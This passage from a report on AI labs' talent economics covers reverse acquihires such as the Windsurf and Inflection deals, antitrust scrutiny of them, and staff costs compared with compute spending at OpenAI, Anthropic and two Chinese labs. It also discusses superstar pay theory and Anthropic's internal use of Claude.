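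A buyer may also pay more to keep a team away from a competitor. According to Torys' *US antitrust regulators concerned with “acqui-hiring” in the tech sector* (2026), Mark Meador, a member of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has warned that companies may hire people simply to stop rivals from getting them. OpenAI had been trying to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. ETCentric's *Cognition Acquires Windsurf Following Google Licensing Deal* attributes the end of those talks to Google, while *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding* attributes it to Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI, which would have given Microsoft access to Windsurf's technology. Either way, Google got founders its rival had wanted, and some of the price may reflect that.

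A company cannot recover the money it paid a start-up's investors if the people it hired leave. David Luan, Adept's former chief executive, announced in February 2026 that he was leaving Amazon, about 20 months after the deal. *Head of Amazon's AGI lab is leaving* (2026) describes him as the latest of several people from Adept to leave, though the co-founder Kelsey Szot was still at Amazon. Google still had Shazeer in January 2026, when Fortune (2026) described him as co-lead of Google's Gemini models.

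### The staff left behind at Windsurf

In an ordinary acquisition, the buyer pays employees for their shares and often lets unvested stock vest early. Google bought no shares in Windsurf and left about 200 employees at the company. People who had joined Windsurf in the previous year received no payout, as would be expected if their stock had a one-year vesting cliff.

The investors softened this by leaving more than $100 million in the company. Several people said the money was enough to pay all the remaining staff at the share price implied by Google's deal. But it belonged to Windsurf rather than its staff, and paying it out would have left little money to run the company, which had just lost its founders.

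Three days after the Google deal became public, Cognition, another maker of AI coding tools, announced that it was buying the rest of Windsurf, including its product, brand, technology, 200 remaining staff and more than 350 business customers. All the employees received equity and faster vesting, as they might have expected in a conventional sale. Cognition did not disclose what it paid, so it is impossible to say how these employees fared compared with the colleagues who went to Google.

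Their rescue depended on a second buyer acting quickly. If Grapevine's summary is right, Character.AI instead protected its staff by using Google's money to buy out its investors and giving ownership to its employees. How well the remaining staff do seems to depend on what the founders and investors choose to negotiate for them.

### Do these deals avoid merger review?

American companies must notify the FTC and the Department of Justice before completing most mergers worth more than $133.9 million (the 2026 threshold). All four deals in the table were well above that. But the law covers purchases of shares or assets, and a company that takes a non-exclusive licence and hires the other company's employees can argue that it has bought neither. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) that in the companies' view "they don't have to file with us at all."

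Warren and the other two senators call the arrangements "de facto mergers" that let big companies escape scrutiny. They point to an existing federal rule under which the authorities ignore any device used to avoid filing and judge a transaction by its substance. In March 2026, the FTC's top antitrust official similarly said the deals appeared designed solely to avoid the reporting requirements (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*).

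The companies reply that they are hiring people, which anyone may do. Microsoft told the CMA that Inflection's employees had resigned individually, that no offer depended on anyone else accepting, and that Inflection still controlled its products and technology. Luan called such deals "perfectly rational" in an interview quoted in *Amazon AGI Labs chief defends his reverse acquihire* (Ha, 2025). Albergotti adds that Amazon could have hired Adept's best people with large bonuses, leaving the investors to bear the loss. Blocking the deals might discourage people from working where they want, or make investors more reluctant to fund start-ups. The FTC had argued in 2023 that talented people should be able to move freely, though it was worried then that powerful companies would lock them in.

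The CMA examined Microsoft's arguments in detail in a decision that Sullivan & Cromwell's *UK Merger Control* (2024) describes as the first published by any competition authority on such a deal. Because the team arrived with shared projects, knowledge and ways of working, the CMA found that Microsoft had gained more than it could have by hiring people and buying assets separately, and that part of Inflection's business had continued inside Microsoft. It also held that acquiring a team and its know-how can be enough to count as a merger, whatever the form of the employment contracts.

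Even so, the CMA cleared the deal in September 2024 after finding that it did no harm to competition. Pi had no more than 5% of British web visits to chatbots, had failed to keep increasing its users, and did not worry its competitors. That finding may not carry over to a stronger start-up such as Windsurf. The CMA's decision to treat the deal as a merger, which Microsoft disputed, also has limits as a precedent. Inflection's revenue was too small to bring the deal under British merger law, so the CMA relied on a test that requires a combined market share of at least 25%. It counted ChatGPT as part of Microsoft's share, which a buyer without such a partner could not have matched.

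The European Commission also took up the Inflection deal at the request of seven member states, but stopped when a court ruling in another case limited its power to review mergers below the usual thresholds. According to Torys, the Commission now encourages national authorities to refer such deals to it.

American inquiries have moved more slowly. The FTC opened an investigation of the Inflection deal in 2024 and questioned Amazon about Adept, and by May 2025 the Department of Justice was investigating Google's deal with Character.AI. Meador said in January 2026 that the FTC could examine unreported deals, according to Bloomberg's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). In March the FTC and the Department of Justice published *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026), in which they expressed concern about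 deals that leave a start-up "intact but not competitively viable" and asked whether the filing rules adequately cover them.

In June the FTC was still studying whether its powers were sufficient. Ferguson told MLex that the agency had become better at finding out about deals before they closed, which matters because completed deals are hard to undo. Apparently neither agency had gone to court to block or reverse one. Ferguson also doubted that AI companies often buy rivals to shut them down, because the market for language models was "so competitive".

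Ferguson urged companies to stop using unusual structures and promised not to hold up lawful mergers. Albergotti had linked the decline in ordinary start-up acquisitions to aggressive enforcement under the previous chair, Lina Khan. But fear of a hostile regulator cannot fully explain the unusual structures, because Google's deal with Windsurf and Nvidia's with Groq both came after Khan had left. Companies may also use them to move quickly. Google announced its deal with Windsurf's founders the same day news broke that OpenAI's bid had collapsed, and a merger review would have given other bidders time to respond.

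## Talent costs as a share of lab spending, and what they mean for competition

Even the largest pay packages were small compared with what the labs spent on computing. Anthropic and two Chinese labs that have published accounts spent roughly three to four times as much on computing as on their entire staff.

Directly comparing pay with spending on computing can mislead because companies account for the two differently. Salaries and cash bonuses use cash immediately, while stock awards count as an expense but use no cash. Capital spending on data centres and chips uses cash at once but becomes an expense gradually, over the years the equipment is in use. Meta reported about $72 billion of capital spending for 2025. Ten pay packages worth $75 million a year each would equal about 1% of that, and because most of the pay would be stock, they would take little cash away from data centres.

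OpenAI's costs are easier to compare. According to Epoch AI, it owned little computing equipment in 2024 and rented what it needed from cloud companies, so its computing bill appears among its operating costs.

### OpenAI's stock awards

OpenAI recorded $4.4 billion of stock-based compensation in 2024, which is 35% of its $12.48 billion total costs if that total includes the stock. Epoch AI's breakdown suggests that it does. OpenAI's computing expenses that year were about $5.8 billion: $3 billion for training models, $1.8 billion for running them for users, and $1 billion for research. Subtracting computing and stock from the total leaves $2.3 billion for cash pay, marketing, offices and everything else. If the total excluded stock, those other items would have cost $6.7 billion, which is implausible for a company of OpenAI's size. The computing figures come from documents that investors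 saw in September 2024, so they are partly projections.

The same subtraction gives an upper limit on OpenAI's cash pay. If the whole $2.3 billion went on salaries and bonuses, staff would account for 54% of costs. The true share was between 35% and 54%, probably closer to 35%.

In 2025 OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million for each of its roughly 4,000 employees, or about $6 billion in total. Its total costs were about $34 billion, which should include the stock awards because American accounting rules treat them as an expense. Stock fell to about 18% of costs in the year of Meta's hiring drive, even though OpenAI gave its staff about a third more stock than in 2024, because total costs nearly tripled.

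No figure for cash pay in 2025 is public. If all 4,000 employees had earned $310,000, the median salary in OpenAI's visa filings, salaries would add $1.2 billion and bring the staff share to about 21%. Bonuses would raise that share a little further.

### Anthropic and two Chinese labs

Anthropic's share-sale filing gives more detail, though mainly for 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), personnel expenses rose 486% from a year earlier to $3.152 billion in the first half of 2026, which implies about $540 million in the first half of 2025. Stock accounted for $1.9 billion of the increase and cash pay for $510 million. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, adds the third quarter, which brings the nine-month total to about $4.85 billion. Computing and infrastructure cost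 $18.8 billion over the same nine months, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*.

Anthropic's total costs, calculated as revenue plus operating loss, were about $34.5 billion for the nine months, and staff made up 14% of them. The staff share fell from 19% in the first half to 10% in the third quarter, partly because of unusual costs. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the third quarter included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' charitable donations. Without those charges, the staff share for the quarter would have been 11%.

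Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's 2025 costs at $9.7 billion, including $2.9 billion for staff and all other non-computing costs. The total now looks too low, because Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*, reports an operating loss of more than $8 billion for the year, which implies costs of over $12.5 billion. Epoch AI had used a projected loss before depreciation, and companies often exclude stock awards from such projections too. If Anthropic did, the $2.9 billion may omit much of what its staff earned.

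Epoch AI's figures for the Chinese labs MiniMax and Z.ai are more reliable because both companies published detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026. The figures include stock awards.

| | Total costs | Staff costs | Staff share | Computing share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $12.48 billion | $4.4 billion (stock only) | 35% | About 46% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $34 billion | About $6 billion (stock only) | 18% | Not published |
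| Anthropic, first nine months of 2026 | $34.5 billion | $4.85 billion | 14% | 55% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $314 million | $48 million | 15% | 57% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $312 million | $72 million | 23% | 62% |

Pay differs greatly despite the similar percentages. Anthropic's third-quarter pay bill of $1.7 billion came to $106,920 per employee per month, or nearly $1.3 million a year. About $1.07 billion of it was stock, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026). At an annual rate, the average across 5,300 employees was about $800,000 in stock and $475,000 in cash and benefits.

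OpenAI's average stock award in 2025 was nearly twice Anthropic's, but the comparison probably makes Anthropic's pay look more restrained than it was. Anthropic granted much of its stock before its valuation rose sharply, and it still records that stock at the old values. At the end of September, it also had $32.3 billion of expense for restricted stock units still to record, or about $6 million per employee. Most of that may be pay for future work. But private companies often make stock awards conditional on a listing and record no expense until it happens. If some of Anthropic's awards worked that way, its accounts up to September understated what it was paying.

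### When does a $300 million researcher pay off?

Spending on compute helps explain why a lab might consider a very large pay package reasonable. The largest offers that Wired attributed to Meta were worth $300 million over four years, or $75 million a year. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's 2024 spending on research and training compute at about $5 billion, including research costs that the company spread over later years. A year's pay under such an offer equals 1.5% of that spending, so a researcher would cover the cost by making all that compute about 1.5% more productive, whether by choosing better experiments or finding a cheaper way to train a model.

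This depends on several assumptions, the most doubtful of which is that one person can affect the whole budget. Someone whose ideas affect only a tenth of the lab's computing would have to improve that tenth by 15%. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. With 70,000 chips, 120 days and $2 per chip-hour, the run would have cost about $400 million. A researcher who worked only on that run would have to cut its cost by 19% to earn back one year's pay.

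A star researcher's contribution should also be measured against that of the person the lab would otherwise have hired. If an engineer on $1 million could have found the same saving, the star adds almost nothing. The gains from several stars don't simply add up, since two of them may have the same idea. A large offer to one person can also raise everyone else's pay, as OpenAI found when it made its special award to about 1,000 staff.

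Other considerations favour the hire. A researcher who leaves early forfeits unvested stock, so the lab does not pay the full $300 million. A better model may also bring in new revenue, which the calculation excludes. The computing bill has grown since 2024, and at $10 billion the required improvement would be only 0.75%. This does not establish that any particular recruit was worth the money, but it does show that the price was not absurd for a company spending billions of dollars on computing.

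### The superstar effect

Epoch AI argues that the best-paid researchers need not be vastly better than their colleagues. It cites the economist Sherwin Rosen's "superstar effect", in which small differences in ability produce large differences in pay. The effect arises only when a worker's output can reach a very large market and buyers cannot replace that worker with several slightly weaker ones. Even the best plumber can fix only one sink at a time, while a singer can reach millions of listeners with one recording. The difference shows up in American wage data, where an actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times the median for actors, compared with 1.4 times for truck drivers.

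AI research appears to meet the first condition, because an improvement to a model reaches all its users at once. Sacra puts Anthropic's 2025 revenue at about $4.6 billion. A change that raised it by 2% would be worth about $92 million a year, while the same percentage increase would bring a consultant with ten clients very little.

For the second condition, Epoch AI imagines a lab with enough computing for ten large experiments. A superstar gets useful insights from three of them and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers does not help much, because they all get insights from the same two experiments. The argument depends heavily on this last assumption, which may be wrong. Researchers with different backgrounds could well learn from different experiments, so two very good researchers might match the superstar. Epoch AI concedes in a note that researchers vary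 in this way.

A large contribution does not guarantee large pay. A researcher with only one possible employer would have little power to claim the $92 million. Top researchers probably did not become several times more skilled between 2024 and mid-2025, but Meta started bidding for them. Competition between employers moved pay towards the high ceiling that the superstar effect had created.

Labs may also pay highly for knowledge of rivals' trade secrets. A researcher from a rival lab knows the results of experiments that would be very expensive to repeat, including the ones that failed. Google DeepMind's use of non-compete clauses is consistent with this explanation, but Matt Deitke's reported $250 million package, among the largest, is not. Deitke came from Vercept, a start-up he had co-founded after leaving a doctoral programme, rather than from a competing frontier lab.

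Deitke's age, 24, also counts against the view that labs were paying for managers. That view fits Ruoming Pang better, since he had led Apple's models team, and Andrew Bosworth said that the very largest offers went to candidates for senior leadership. Noam Brown, Epoch AI's example of a researcher whom two lesser ones could not replace, has also described himself as a manager at OpenAI. It is hard to say how much of such people's pay is for research and how much is for running a team.

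The belief that labs are in a race adds to all of these. If the first company to automate large parts of human work stands to earn trillions of dollars, even a tiny improvement in a lab's chances of being first is worth a great deal. Epoch AI compares this with high-frequency traders, who spend huge sums to trade a fraction of a second sooner, with almost no benefit to society. Companies that are behind, as Meta was, have the most reason to pay for speed.

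Labs may also have misjudged what researchers are worth, a possibility that Epoch AI mentions only in a note but that deserves more attention. When several companies bid for someone whose value none of them can measure, the winner is likely to be whichever overestimated it most. Current measures of research skill are very poor. RE-Bench, a test from the evaluation group METR, uses small, isolated tasks that little resemble work on a frontier model. Without a good measure, there is no way to tell whether high pay reflects a large difference in skill, a small one that the market magnified, or a mistake.

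The superstar effect is the best single explanation for why such large offers could make sense, because it can explain them without anyone being a hundred times better than a colleague. But the effect does not show that the best researchers are only slightly better, and labs were clearly paying for other things as well in individual packages.

### Start-ups, shareholders and universities

A small lab needs a much larger productivity gain to justify the same pay. MiniMax spent $142 million on research computing in nine months, or about $190 million a year. A researcher paid $75 million would have to make that computing 40% more productive to cover the cost. The figure would be about 20% at Z.ai and under 2% at Anthropic, using Epoch AI's estimate for 2025. The same person is worth more to a company with more computing, so the richest labs can outbid a start-up even when both judge the person's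 ability correctly. Researchers who want computing for their own experiments also have that reason to choose the richer lab.

Yet companies with small payrolls have still been able to compete. MiniMax spent $48 million on its entire staff over nine months, well under a single $75 million annual pay package. Sacra lists Chinese labs among Anthropic's competitors, especially those offering open-weight models, which customers can download and adapt. Lower wages in China account for some of the saving, and companies that follow the leaders can learn from work the leaders paid for. A company can evidently sell a useful model without matching Meta's pay, but it is less clear whether a lab can build one of the most advanced models on such a payroll.

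An American start-up usually competes for talent by offering stock that may multiply in value. This dilutes existing shareholders, who end up with a smaller percentage of the company. Anthropic's $32.3 billion of unrecorded stock expense equals about 3% of its $965 billion valuation in May 2026. The dilution is likely to be larger, because the expense reflects the value of the awards when Anthropic granted them. The company planned to issue about 801 million new shares in its listing, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). At the final price of $83 each, those would raise about $66.5 billion, roughly twice the unrecorded expense. Shareholders may think the dilution worthwhile while the valuation is rising. If it stops rising, the company will have to offer more shares for the same pay, which will speed up dilution when investors are least happy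 about it.

Universities cannot offer the stock or computing power that the labs do. By Epoch AI's estimates, a postdoc could earn about 20 times as much in an ordinary research job at a frontier lab. Pay figures alone do not show how many academics left for higher pay, and some would have left anyway to work on the largest models. Losing academics could slowly weaken competition, because universities train the researchers whom all the labs later hire, and start-ups depend more than Meta does on openly published research.

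### Where researchers went, and what Meta got

Pay does not fully explain why people move between the labs. The venture firm SignalFire found in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Some of the imbalance arose because Anthropic was hiring quickly and had only about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so few people could leave it. But Anthropic was not the highest bidder, since it refused to match Meta's offers.

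However, Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion in May 2026, according to Sacra. At that rate, stock worth $5 million at the earlier valuation would have grown to about $78 million. New shares sold in the three funding rounds in between would lower that to a little over $60 million, and shares issued to staff and others would lower it further. An employee who turned down Meta in July 2025 could not have known the stock would rise this much, but gains on that scale make it risky to treat refusals of high pay as proof that pay did not matter.

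More than a year of extraordinary pay for researchers had apparently not made Meta a leading supplier of AI models to businesses and programmers by late 2026. Its new division produced the Muse models that year, but Meta does not appear among the main competitors in Sacra's late-2026 profile of Anthropic, which sells largely to those customers. The profile discusses OpenAI, Google and the Chinese labs. Meta's absence is weak evidence about the quality of Muse, because Meta builds mainly for its own apps.

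Meta's results can't settle whether its hiring worked. Even if its models had improved more, the cause could have been the tens of billions of dollars it was also spending on computing, and without the recruits it might have fallen further behind. Anthropic is a more useful comparison. It kept to fixed pay levels and took in $33.2 billion of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so a lab could succeed without individual bidding wars. It could do so partly because it already had a strong team, which Meta was trying to assemble in a few months.

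### Claude's work beside the payroll

Anthropic's filing also compares its staff costs with its own use of AI. Neely (2026), in *AI spend behaves like payroll (Anthropic)*, reports that the company's internal use of Claude, valued at customer prices, grew more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. In April, the monthly value of that use exceeded monthly personnel costs (excluding stock) for the first time. Those personnel costs averaged about $210 million a month in the third quarter.

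Anthropic spent less than that on running Claude for its staff. As Neely points out, the company does not pay itself retail prices, and the filing does not give the actual cost. Heavy use does not prove that Claude did an equivalent amount of useful work. The comparison also leaves out stock, which was most of what Anthropic's employees earned in the third quarter.

Epoch AI expects AI assistance to raise top researchers' pay even further, because someone with good judgement will be able to direct far more work. The researchers who told Axios that high pay might not last instead expected AI to do the work itself. Anthropic's hiring does not yet support the second view. Its workforce grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, to about 5,300, even as its use of Claude rose sharply. But total headcount includes sales and support staff, and it could keep growing for some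 time after demand for star researchers starts to fall.
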